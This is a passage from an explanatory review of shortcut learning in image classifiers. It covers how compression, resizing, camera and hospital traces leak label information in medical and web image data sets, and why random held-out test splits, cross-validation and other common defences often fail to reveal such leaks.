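These results show that the cues are in the data. The researchers then trained one network on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images to see how much COVIDx as a whole could mislead a classifier. The COVIDx network had an AUROC of 1.00 on its own test set, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three medical data sets. The Henry Ford network reached 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on the others.

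The comparison is good evidence that COVIDx contains shortcuts and that the network relied on them, but not that contrast and sharpness were the main ones, because the markers or other differences between the sources could have caused the same drop. To test contrast alone, one could change only the contrast of the COVIDx test images and measure how the predictions change.

### The frame around the lungs

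The shoulder experiment changed how the body was framed within an X-ray. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) defines "framing sensitivity" as the tendency of a prediction to change when the evidence's surroundings change, but measures it from heatmaps, as the share of the highlighting that falls outside the lungs.

For a DenseNet-121 trained to distinguish COVID-19, viral pneumonia, other lung opacity and normal X-rays, this share was 32.5%. After the researchers trained the network to concentrate its heatmaps on the lungs, the share fell to 27.0% and the F1 score rose from 0.898 to 0.926. The F1 score combines the fraction of cases found with the fraction of positive predictions that are correct.

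These figures don't show how predictions would change with a different frame. The closest measurement is for small rotations, though these move the lungs as well as the frame. They changed the predicted class in 11.8% of cases before the extra training and 9.8% after it.

The heatmap measure may not be reliable either. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used it again in August and reported that 90.4% of the ordinary DenseNet-121's highlighting was inside the lungs, compared with 67.5% in June. Both papers used the same image collection and give identical counts of correct and incorrect predictions for this network, so the difference probably comes from how the heatmaps were calculated.

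Even a heatmap entirely inside the lungs wouldn't rule out a shortcut, because sharpness, contrast and compression traces are present there too. Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most regions of an X-ray.

Class balancing may also have introduced a leak in both papers. To get 5,000 images per class, the researchers removed surplus images from the normal and lung opacity classes and filled the other two with flipped, rotated, brightness-adjusted and blurred copies. Of the 5,000 viral pneumonia images, 3,655 were altered copies, while none of the normal images were. A network could use blur, or the empty corners that a 20-degree rotation often leaves, as evidence of disease. The researchers also made the copies before dividing the images into training and test sets, so versions of the same X-ray could end up in both.

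### Acquisition settings and patient race

Networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images, but researchers have struggled to explain how. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) tested several obvious explanations. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, while networks given chest X-rays reached 0.92 to 0.99 even among patients with similar body-mass indexes. In the mammogram tests, breast density and age together predicted race with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the images.

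Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way hospitals take X-rays partly explains how AI models can predict a patient's race from them. For example, if patients of one race more often had their X-rays taken with portable machines, race would correlate with those machines' settings, and a network could use the settings to predict race.

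Lotter connects this to underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) defines as calling a sick patient healthy. This error is especially harmful because the patient may go without treatment. When Lotter reduced the influence of the acquisition factors, the difference in underdiagnosis between groups shrank.

The type of X-ray machine could cause underdiagnosis. Suppose a network gives a patient with pneumonia a score of 0.55 on a fixed machine but 0.45 on a portable one, and the hospital treats every score above 0.5 as a sign of disease. The network will miss this patient on the portable machine. If one racial group is X-rayed on portable machines more often, the network will miss more of that group's sick patients, even though it never predicts race. A separate cut-off for each type of machine would reduce the difference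 without using race.

Lotter's results link acquisition settings to both race prediction and underdiagnosis, but they don't show that these settings fully explain either. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (August 2026) attributes the differences between groups to using one decision threshold for everyone. The two explanations are compatible. In the example, the portable machine lowers the score, but the patient goes undiagnosed only because the hospital uses the same threshold for both machines.

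### Compression and colour in tissue images

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue pink and purple before examining them under a microscope. Laboratories stain and scan slides differently, so researchers often use software to make the colours more alike. They did this for NCT-CRC-HE, a popular colorectal cancer data set with nine classes of image, including fat, muscle, mucus and tumour. According to its page, *100,000 histological images of human colorectal cancer and healthy tissue* (2018), all the training images measure 224 by 224 pixels and went through the same colour normalisation. The 7,180 test images come from 50 other patients.

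Ignatov and Malivenko (2024) found that images in the NCT-CRC-HE dataset were processed differently depending on their class. The files are TIFFs, but the pixels contain traces of JPEG compression. From the visible damage, they estimated a JPEG quality factor of 30 to 60 for many images of fat and background, and above 70 for classes such as debris and normal mucosa. Quality also varied within most classes, which suggests that the images went through several pipelines.

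The colour normalisation also seems to have damaged the images. Almost half of the test images of debris have an unnatural blue tint, probably because the software produced blue values above the maximum of 255 and then cut them off. Most of the background images are so distorted that they no longer have any biological meaning.

To find out how much of the task colour alone could solve, Ignatov and Malivenko trained simple classifiers and compared them with neural networks:

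| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 11.1% |
| Average red, green and blue | 53.8% |
| Colour histogram | 82.2% |
| Features from a network trained on everyday photographs | 92.2% |
| Whole image, small network trained on this data set | 97.7% |

The colour histogram divides the values in each colour channel into 16 ranges and counts the pixels in each range. These 48 counts contain no information about the shape or arrangement of cells, yet they were enough to classify four out of five images correctly.

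However, some of this accuracy comes from real colour differences between tissue types rather than leakage. The purple stain collects in cell nuclei, so dense groups of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, look purple, while fat looks mostly white. Classification by histogram was correct for 94.2% of the fat images and 90.2% of the lymphocyte images, but for only 46.1% of the images of connective tissue around tumours. The experiment can't separate the natural colours of the tissue from the effects of staining and normalisation.

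Ignatov and Malivenko also tested whether neural networks relied on compression and colour by compressing the test images at a quality factor of 20 or shifting their hues. Heavy compression reduced the accuracy of DeepCMorph, a large network designed to recognise cell shapes, from 97.0% to 88.1%, while the small network's accuracy fell only from 97.7% to 96.0%. The strongest hue shifts lowered DeepCMorph's accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points and the small network's by about 1 to 2.

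The researchers conclude that large networks trained on this data set tend to use such low-level properties. But DeepCMorph's larger losses could also come from ordinary fragility. The small network may have been more robust because its training included random noise, blur and colour changes.

The kinds of errors would be more informative than the overall accuracy, because if DeepCMorph had learned that heavy compression indicates fat or background, it should have mistaken compressed images of other tissues for those two classes in particular. There is good evidence that the processing differs between classes, but much weaker evidence that networks rely on the difference, because Ignatov and Malivenko report only overall accuracy for this test. Other researchers have continued to use the data set, and Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) cite examples from 2024 and 2025 in *Quantifying Color and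 Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*.

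## Do large pretrained vision models pick up these cues too?

The medical classifiers each learned one task from their own collection of images. Many developers now start instead from an encoder, a network that others have already trained on millions or billions of varied pictures and that turns each picture into a list of numbers. Developers often keep the encoder frozen (unchanged) and train only a small classifier on its output. Many encoders retain information about compression settings and camera models despite the variety of their training pictures, and this information can affect which pictures get similar lists of numbers.

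### Naming the data set

The first hint came from *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, in which Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 image collections then used in research and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Much of this was due to content, since some collections had more city streets and others more single objects. But the classifier was also right 61% of the time when the pictures were only cropped cars from five collections, compared with 20% for guessing. Some differences between the cars were easy to see, such as the side views common in Caltech-101 and the many racing cars in ImageNet. Torralba and Efros didn't test resolution or compression separately.

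Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with YFCC, CC and DataComp, three much larger and supposedly more varied web collections. A network trained on a million pictures from each identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures. Twenty researchers who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%, where random guessing would get 33.3%. Even a network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, which suggests that some of the cues are simple.

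To find out whether the network relied on traces such as compression, Liu and He altered all the training and test pictures in the same way and trained it again:

| Change to every picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Strong colour changes | 80.2% |
| Strong blur | 78.1% |
| Strong noise | 75.1% |
| Reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 78.4% |
| Reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4% |

They concluded that low-level traces were not the main cause. The result at 64 pixels is good evidence for this, because shrinking a picture that far removes most of the fine detail that carries these traces. Their argument about image size is weaker. In the main experiment, they applied the usual resizing and central crop to each test picture so that the network couldn't directly use differences in size or shape. But resizing leaves traces of the original size, and Saleknia and Sabokrou's experiment with meaningless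 textures showed that networks trained on this task respond to them.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried to isolate these traces. They resized each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, returned it to its original size and subtracted the result from the original. Networks trained only on these difference images named the collection correctly 88 to 89% of the time, more often than networks trained on the pictures themselves. These results probably overstate the role of resizing. The difference images contain the fine detail lost in shrinking, including the outlines of objects. They also make a picture's original size much more obvious than an ordinary resized picture does, because a picture smaller than 224 pixels loses almost nothing and its difference image is nearly blank.

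Content clearly matters as well. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) had a model describe each picture, then trained a classifier on the descriptions alone. The classifier identified the correct dataset for 63.8% of one-sentence captions and 66.1% of longer ones, even though text contains no compression or resizing traces. For instance, YFCC has more outdoor scenes, and DataComp has more products on plain backgrounds.

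The researchers also passed the pictures through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which should weaken compression traces. Accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 77.4%. However, a blurry enlarged thumbnail stays blurry, so this doesn't rule out that the model uses image size. We can't tell how much of the original accuracy comes from content and how much from traces, because many pictures probably contain enough of both to be classified by either.

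All these networks were trained to name the collection an image came from. For an encoder in ordinary use, it matters more whether its features contain this information without such training. Liu and He froze an encoder that had learned from ImageNet without labels, trained only a final linear layer to name the collection, and reached 76.2% accuracy. Saleknia and Sabokrou used frozen DINOv2 features to distinguish DataComp images from copies enlarged by a super-resolution program, which adds plausible detail. A linear classifier was right 76.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Both groups showed the same scenes, so content couldn't help, but the classifier may have detected artifacts of the program rather than the change in resolution.

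### Recovering the processing from an encoder's output

Ramos and colleagues tested this more systematically with 47 frozen encoders. Of these, 24 were contrastive vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its own caption. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP. Another 11 learned to predict ImageNet's labels. The remaining 12, including DINOv2, were self-supervised, meaning they learned from pictures without labels or captions.

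The researchers processed each training picture with a randomly chosen option, ran it through the encoder and trained a linear classifier to recover the option from the output. They did this separately for four kinds of processing:

| Processing | Options | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Three quality factors (75, 85, 95), each with full or reduced colour resolution | 17% |
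| Sharpening | None and two strengths | 33% |
| Resizing | Half, original or double size | 33% |
| Interpolation | Four methods | 25% |

On ImageNet pictures, contrastive models could exceed 80% accuracy in identifying compression, sharpening and resizing. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, though the best models still did well above chance. Several label-trained encoders also did well, most of them versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, so models can retain these traces without learning from captions. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

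Because the options were random, the scene gave no clue to the right answer. Each encoder also resized the pictures to its own input size, so the traces had to survive that step too. A linear classifier only computes weighted sums of the encoder's outputs, so any classifier a developer builds on the same encoder could easily use the information too.

Camera settings are harder to study because researchers can't assign them to a photograph afterwards. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their camera metadata and made sure that no photographer appeared in both the training and test sets. But people use different cameras for different subjects, so a classifier could guess that a close-up of a bird was taken with a long lens without detecting any trace the lens left in the image.

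To prevent this, they masked the central 95% of each picture, leaving only a thin frame. The encoders could then no longer recognise what ImageNet photographs showed. With every contrastive model, a linear classifier could still identify the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and with some models more than 30%. None of the self-supervised encoders reached 30%. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

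These accuracies are low, but they come from a small part of each picture. Accuracy was higher without the mask. Some of that gain may come from the subject of the photograph and some from more pixels with the camera's traces.

### When processing outweighs content

An encoder may retain a trace without harming recognition. To test for harm, Ramos and colleagues classified each ImageNet test picture by finding the ten training pictures with the most similar encoder outputs and taking a vote among their labels. They then varied which training pictures were processed the same way as the test picture.

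A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose the test picture shows a barn. Its similarity to other barns is 0.70 and to churches 0.66, and sharing the same JPEG settings adds 0.06:

| Training pictures with the same settings as the test picture | Similarity to barns | Similarity to churches |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| None | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Only barns | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Only churches | 0.70 | 0.72 |

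In the first two rows, the barns are more similar to the test picture than the churches are, by the same margin in both. In the third row, the settings help, and in the fourth, they make the churches more similar than the barns.

Recognition tended to improve when only pictures of the same class shared the test picture's processing, and it got worse when only pictures of other classes shared it. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made little difference. Contrastive models were the most sensitive and self-supervised ones the least.

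Accuracy was typically only slightly lower when none of the training pictures shared the test picture's processing than when all of them did. Most robustness tests use training pictures that don't share the test picture's processing, so they would miss most of this effect.

*Invisible Shortcuts*, an August 2026 follow-up by the same group, measures this effect in a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. Accuracy differed between the helpful and harmful arrangements by 2.7 percentage points for compression and 4.2 for resizing, which is modest for a network that is 78.2% accurate on unaltered pictures.

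Both arrangements are extreme, because the researchers had to process the training set differently for each test picture. When they assigned the processing at random, which is closer to ordinary use, accuracy usually fell only slightly. But a data set with a leak can resemble the harmful arrangement. In GenImage, for example, a fake compressed as a JPEG shares its format only with the real photographs.

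A second test used real differences between cameras. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone released in 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner among photographs of other things. In one version, these other photographs came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, and in the other, from the same type as its partner.

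Every encoder did worse when the wrong answers shared the query's camera type. One encoder found the partner almost every time in the easier version but less than 85% of the time in the harder one. The gap was again largest for contrastive models. No one had edited these photographs to create the effect, so this is stronger evidence of practical harm than the compression test. The result doesn't show which trace was responsible, because old cameras and recent phones may differ in colour, sharpness, noise and compression.

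### Why encoders become sensitive

*Invisible Shortcuts* proposes that the training data contain weak leaks. If photographs of some subjects tend to have particular JPEG or camera settings, detecting those settings helps an encoder predict the labels or captions it is trained on.

The researchers first compared networks trained on ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k. JPEG settings are more strongly associated with class in ImageNet-21k (Cramér's V of 0.067) than in ImageNet-1k (0.047). Four types of network were all more sensitive to processing and camera settings when trained on ImageNet-21k.

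ImageNet-21k still has the stronger association after correcting for chance, which alone would give a V of about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k. Subtracting the squares of these values from the squares of the measured ones leaves about 0.038 and 0.054, respectively. But the comparison is observational. ImageNet-21k also has ten times as many images (roughly 14 million) and many more classes, and the training recipes differed slightly. Any of these differences could affect how much low-level detail a network retains.

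A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each of ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes. They recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise. At *p* = 0, the setting is unrelated to the class, and at *p* = 100%, every picture in a class has the same setting. Cramér's V roughly equals *p*, so it is about 0.8 when *p* = 80%.

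About 45 classes share each JPEG setting, so a network that identified the setting perfectly could guess the class from it alone only about 2% of the time. The settings help mainly when combined with the image's content, for instance in choosing between two similar breeds of dog.

The researchers trained a separate ResNet-50 on each version of the data. On test pictures compressed according to the same rule, accuracy rose as the link between JPEG settings and class became stronger. On the original test pictures, weak links made no noticeable difference, but strong ones clearly reduced accuracy. The networks had therefore learned to use the settings instead of relying more on features that work without them. The researchers got the same results with two vision transformers, and also when they tied the amount of resizing to the class instead of the JPEG settings.

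Stronger links also made it easier to recover the JPEG settings from the networks' output. Other properties became easier to recover too, including resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture (the size of the lens opening), although the researchers hadn't tied any of these to the classes. The networks seem to have become more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general.

In all the networks examined, a classifier could recover the settings well from the output of the early layers. This became harder in the later layers of the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, which suggests that the network discards the information once it is no longer useful. In a network trained with a strong link, recovering the settings became easier in the later layers.

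In another version of the experiment, the researchers gave some classes a fixed setting and left the others random. This seemed to increase sensitivity more than spreading a partial link over all classes. This matters because a low V for a whole data set can hide strong links in a few classes.

The experiment shows that links between JPEG settings and classes can cause sensitivity to those settings, but the strongest links it tested are far stronger than any measured in ImageNet. It is less clear how much of an ordinary encoder's sensitivity comes from such links. At *p* = 0, the JPEG settings were almost impossible to recover, which is consistent with the links causing the sensitivity. However, random recompression may also teach a network to ignore compression, much as random colour changes teach it to ignore colour.

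The researchers also trained a network on Stable Diffusion images, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. A linear classifier could still identify an image's compression from this network's output 29.9% of the time and its resizing 61.6% of the time, compared with 37.3% and 63.4% for a network trained on real ImageNet photographs. The researchers suggest that Stable Diffusion had learned to reproduce the processing traces that go with each subject. A network may also become somewhat sensitive to processing even when processing and subject are unrelated in its training data.

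The training method matters too. Self-supervised encoders usually learn from copies of a picture with strong changes in colour and sharpness, so their training rewards ignoring such details. When Ramos and colleagues added these changes to the training of a CLIP-style model, it became much harder to tell from the model's output how an image had been processed. But SigLIP, another contrastive model, is trained without such strong changes and still retains relatively little information about compression, so they can't be the whole explanation.

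### Camera settings and captions

CLIP and similar models learn from captions instead of class labels. *Invisible Shortcuts* examined such data by taking about 40 million pictures from a version of LAION that still had camera metadata and sorting their captions into 6,238 topics. Camera settings varied with the topic. For example, football photographs tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand further from the players.

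They then built three training sets of 6.4 million pictures each. The first was a random sample, with a V of 0.255 between topic and the combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure time and light sensitivity. They selected pictures to lower V to 0.166 in the second set and raise it to 0.396 in the third. These values aren't comparable with those for ImageNet because they concern different settings and different numbers of categories.

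The researchers trained CLIP-style models on each set. Models trained on the set with the strongest link were consistently the most easily misled by processing and camera type, and the worst at recognising ImageNet classes. Models trained on the set with the weakest link tended to be the least misled and the best at recognition. A classifier's accuracy at recovering the settings from the models' output followed a less consistent pattern.

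Unlike the JPEG experiment, this one used pictures as they came from the web, and even the random sample had a clear association. But selecting pictures to change V also changes the mix of subjects, which could affect recognition by itself. Subjects common in one set were generally common in the others, so the mix is probably not the main reason for the differences.

### Sensitivity can be useful

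Some tasks depend on fine pixel patterns. Frozen CLIP features are good for detecting AI-generated images, and both papers suggest that this is because they retain so much low-level detail. To test this, the researchers used the ResNet-50s from the JPEG experiment to classify pictures as real or generated, giving each picture the label of its nearest neighbour. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet was right 57.3% of the time on average, slightly better than guessing. The networks trained with *p* at 50% and 100% did better.

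This supports the idea, but a network that has learned to detect JPEG settings would also score better if the real and generated test pictures differed in format. Repeating the test with both groups saved in the same format and at the same size could separate the two explanations.

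## Why does a held-out test set fail to reveal the leak?

When researchers tied JPEG settings to ImageNet's classes, networks trained with a stronger link were more accurate on test pictures that followed the same rule. Most test sets follow the same rule as the training data, because researchers usually make them by setting aside a random part of the data. Geirhos and colleagues note that the vast majority of machine learning benchmarks rely on tests of this kind.

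### What a random split preserves

Suppose each picture has content *c*, a processing trace *t* and a label *y*. Their joint distribution is how often each combination occurs in the data set. A random split ignores all three when assigning pictures to the training or test set, so both sets have the same joint distribution apart from sampling error. For example, if black bars are more common in pictures labelled "barn" in the training set, the same is true in the test set.

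Training searches for a rule *f* that is right as often as possible on the training pictures. The test then estimates how often *f* is right on new pictures from the same distribution, but its users need to know how often it is right on the pictures they will give it:

$$A_{\text{test}}(f)\approx P_{\text{data}}\big(f(c,t)=y\big),\qquad A_{\text{use}}(f)=P_{\text{use}}\big(f(c,t)=y\big).$$

A held-out test set drawn from the same data as the training set estimates accuracy on pictures where the trace left by processing has the same relation to the label as in training. If that relation is different in use, accuracy there can be far from the estimate. A larger test set doesn't help, because it only estimates the same number more precisely. At an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 test pictures and about 0.07 with 100,000.

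### When the trace outweighs the content

Suppose there are equal numbers of barns and churches, and 95% of the barns but only 5% of the churches have black bars. A classifier that looks only at the building is right 80% of the time in each class. Within each class, buildings are equally easy to recognise with and without bars. The two sources of evidence then combine as follows:

| Building points to | Bars point to | Share of pictures |
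|---|---|---|
| Correct class | Correct class | 76% |
| Wrong class | Correct class | 19% |
| Correct class | Wrong class | 4% |
| Wrong class | Wrong class | 1% |

The building and the bars indicate different labels in 23% of the pictures, and the bars are right in most of these (19% of all pictures). The most accurate rule therefore follows the bars whenever the two conflict. When they agree, following either gives the same answer, so this rule always matches the bars and scores 95%. A classifier that ignores the bars scores 80%, so a developer who picks the model with the best test score will pick the one that relies on the bars.

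If an app then uses the classifier on images where bars are equally common in both classes, its accuracy falls to 50%, while the classifier that ignores the bars still scores 80%. The classifier that relies on the bars may still have learned something about buildings. If it outputs probabilities, the building still affects them, so its AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.65 rather than to 0.5.

Müller and Berens use test sets that keep, remove or reverse the link between a confounder and the label. On three such sets, the classifier that follows the bars would score 95%, 50% and 5% respectively, and the one that ignores them would score 80% on each.

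The random test set contains some evidence of the leak. Among 1,000 test pictures, about 50 are barns without bars or churches with them, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. But these mistakes look like an ordinary 5% error rate unless someone sorts the pictures by whether they have bars. If all barns and no churches had bars, the test set would contain no such pictures. The COVID-19 data set that took each class from a separate source lacked them too.

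The most accurate rule here follows the trace over the content because the trace is more reliable. If the building alone gave the right answer 97% of the time, the most accurate rule would follow the building whenever the building and the bars indicated different classes, and adding bars at random would not lower its accuracy.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The barn classifier is an example of a structural failure, a term from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The best rule for the data has to use the misleading cue, so every well-trained model should have the same defect.

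They distinguish this from underspecification, where many different rules score about equally well on the training distribution. The rule a network learns then depends on accidents of training, such as its random starting weights. This could happen with a leak if the buildings and the bars both predicted the label almost perfectly. One network might learn to use the buildings and another the bars, and both would get about the same score on the test set.

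D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracy on the standard test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

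The researchers found a similar problem in ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks' AUROCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 photographs came from that type of camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, but the researchers calculated that this difference was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

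These experiments show that networks with equal test scores can behave very differently. They changed the image quality or the camera but not the link between a preprocessing trace and the label, so they don't show how often one network relies on a preprocessing shortcut while an otherwise identical copy doesn't.

### What the usual defences catch

Researchers have several ways to make a test stricter or a model more robust, and each deals with a different problem:

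| Defence | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | Results that depend on one lucky split | Traces that occur in every part of the data |
| Splitting by patient | Recognition of individual patients | Traces that many patients share |
| Removing duplicates | Memorised pictures | Traces that different pictures share |
| Keeping hospitals separate | Traces specific to a hospital | Traces with the same link to the label at all hospitals |
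| External data | Traces whose link to the label differs there | Traces whose link is the same in both data sets |
| Random augmentation | Traces that the random changes cover up | All other traces |

In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts called folds and test on each in turn after training on the rest. If they form the folds at random, each fold has the same link between trace and label. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about differences in how hospitals acquire their data.

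Held-out results can be misleading, as a popular collection of children's chest X-rays shows. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on this collection to predict pneumonia from file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and JPEG tables. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation within the training data, but 0.496, about chance level, on the official test set.

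The official test set exposed the problem because its files happen to differ from the training files. Some researchers instead combine all the images and split them again at random. About 89% of the images in each new test set would then come from the original training and validation files, so a model that relied on the leak would appear to have learned the task.

The networks that Vangala and colleagues trained on the X-rays themselves did much better than chance on the official test set, so they can't have relied only on these file properties. A ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.949 and recognised 98% of the pneumonia cases, but it also labelled about a third of the healthy children as having pneumonia. The official test set differed most from the training data in its healthy X-rays. A shortcut could explain these false alarms, but so could other differences between the two sets, and the researchers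 couldn't determine the cause.

The problem remained even though Vangala and colleagues had deleted exact copies and their main search for near-duplicates had found no test image with a close match in the training data. A search for exact copies can miss the same picture saved in two formats, because the files contain different bytes.

### Splitting by patient

When a data set contains several images of each patient, a random split can put some in the training set and others in the test set. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, tested the effect of this on brain scans, which consist of many similar slices. They randomly labelled 200 people as healthy or as having Alzheimer's disease, so the labels were unrelated to the scans. Three networks still reached about 95% accuracy when slices from the same person could be in both sets, but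 about 50% when each person's slices were kept in one set.

The networks had evidently learned to recognise individual brains and remember their labels. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) points out a similar risk in data sets of eye photographs, where one of a patient's eyes can be in the training set and the other in the test set.

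Splitting by patient keeps images of the same patient from appearing in both the training and test sets, but a scanner leaves the same kind of trace in images of hundreds of patients. Ong Ly and colleagues split 13 data sets by patient, including X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings, lung sounds and clinical notes. The average AUROC was still 0.87 on test data from the original source but only 0.68 on data from elsewhere. For one COVID-19 classifier, it fell from 0.99 to 0.64.

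The researchers attribute the gap mainly to shortcuts based on how the data were acquired. Differences between the patients, or in how doctors diagnosed them, could also have contributed.

### Keeping hospitals separate

A stricter form of cross-validation keeps all the images from each hospital in the same fold, so the model is always tested on hospitals it hasn't seen. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) compared this with ordinary cross-validation in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*. They used tissue images from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection that many hospitals contributed to.

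Networks could recognise the contributing hospital with an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer. The usual methods for making stain colours more alike lowered these averages only modestly, leaving them above 0.85.

The researchers then trained networks to predict 58 characteristics, such as mutations, tumour type and survival. They used an optimisation method to divide the hospitals among three folds so that each fold had a similar proportion of every outcome. Keeping the hospitals separate lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. The networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 characteristics that they could predict under ordinary cross-validation.

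The effect varied with the task. For breast cancer patients, the AUROC for predicting genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about the same as guessing. Predictions of features that pathologists can see in the tissue, such as tumour grade, mostly changed little.

A smaller test supports the explanation that the networks had used the hospital to predict ancestry. The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer images whose patients were mostly of African ancestry. Networks trained on images from that hospital more often misclassified its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry, but there were only three such patients.

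Howard and colleagues think staining was the main cause of the hospital signatures. They didn't separately test whether networks could detect compression, but they cite earlier work that found a strong effect of JPEG quality in the same collection.

The method can also be too strict. Patients differ between hospitals, and Howard and colleagues warn that separating the hospitals can hide a real biological association if it occurs at only one. The estimates are less stable too, because there are far fewer hospitals than patients. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured this trade-off with 103,438 recordings of the heart's electrical activity from five sources. They trained on four sources, estimated the AUROC by cross-validation and compared the estimate with the actual AUROC on the fifth.

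For a ResNet, random folds overestimated the AUROC by 0.112 on average. Keeping the sources separate reduced the average error to −0.006, but the standard deviation of the errors rose from 0.113 to 0.137, so any single estimate can still be far off.

Putting different sources in the training and test sets doesn't work when each class comes from its own source, because holding out either source removes a whole class from training. It also misses a leak that every source shares, such as when all the hospitals use a script that crops only the positive images.

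Large pretrained models still need such tests. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten encoders for tissue images and traced errors in classifying cancer type to images of other classes from the same hospital. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such encoders on data from 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in every encoder. Correcting the encoders' output considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but didn't eliminate it.

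### External data made by the same recipe

An external test set comes from outside the original data set, such as from another hospital or research group. It exposes a leak only if the trace relates to the label differently there. A detector that had learned "JPEG means real" on GenImage could pass an external test on most of the other data sets that Grommelt and colleagues compared, because those also store real photographs as JPEG and fakes as PNG.

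The link can also be weaker in the external data without disappearing. If the bars in the barn example matched the class 90% of the time in a second data set, a classifier that follows them would score 90% there. A drop from 95% to 90% looks like good generalisation, but the classifier still ignores the building whenever it conflicts with the bars.

DeGrave and colleagues suspect that shortcuts of this kind account for some of their COVID-19 classifiers' remaining performance at new hospitals.

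### Random changes during training

Random augmentation changes training pictures each time the network sees them, for example by flipping, cropping or recolouring them. This can weaken a shortcut if it makes the trace unreliable. But random flips don't remove compression traces, and random crops, blur and colour changes didn't stop Saleknia and Sabokrou's networks from picking up a picture's original size.

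Strong random colour changes only partly helped in Howard and colleagues' experiments. With these changes, 89% of the previously predictable characteristics still had a lower AUROC when the researchers kept hospitals separate, compared with 91% without the changes. But fewer characteristics became undetectable.

An ordinary test set can make successful augmentation look like a mistake. If random padding stopped the barn classifier from using the bars, its test accuracy would fall from 95% to 80%. A developer who relied on that score would probably remove the augmentation.

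### When using the cue is legitimate

All these objections assume that the trace will relate to the label differently once the model is in use. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with portable machines, and a pneumonia classifier gives those images higher scores. If the hospital continues this practice, the machine type will remain useful evidence for next year's patients. Leinonen and colleagues accept that random splits can give reliable estimates for future patients from the same source.

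The type of machine then isn't a leak at this hospital, and removing it could make the classifier less accurate for no benefit.

In the barn example, if the bars become random in a share *s* of the pictures and stay as informative as before in the rest, a classifier that follows the bars scores 0.95 − 0.45*s*. That is still above 80% as long as *s* is less than a third.

But average accuracy isn't all that matters. If portable machines predicted pneumonia as well as the bars predict barns, 5% of pneumonia patients would be X-rayed on fixed machines. A classifier that relied on the type of machine would miss all of these patients, even though 80% of them could be recognised from their lungs.

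An accurate cue may also give its users no new information. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink can be excellent evidence because it reflects the doctor's judgement and perhaps information that isn't in the photograph. But if the classifier is supposed to help the doctor reach that judgement, the ink won't be there yet. A doctor who orders a portable X-ray already knows that the patient is very ill. If the classifier's score reflects the same fact, the doctor may count it twice.

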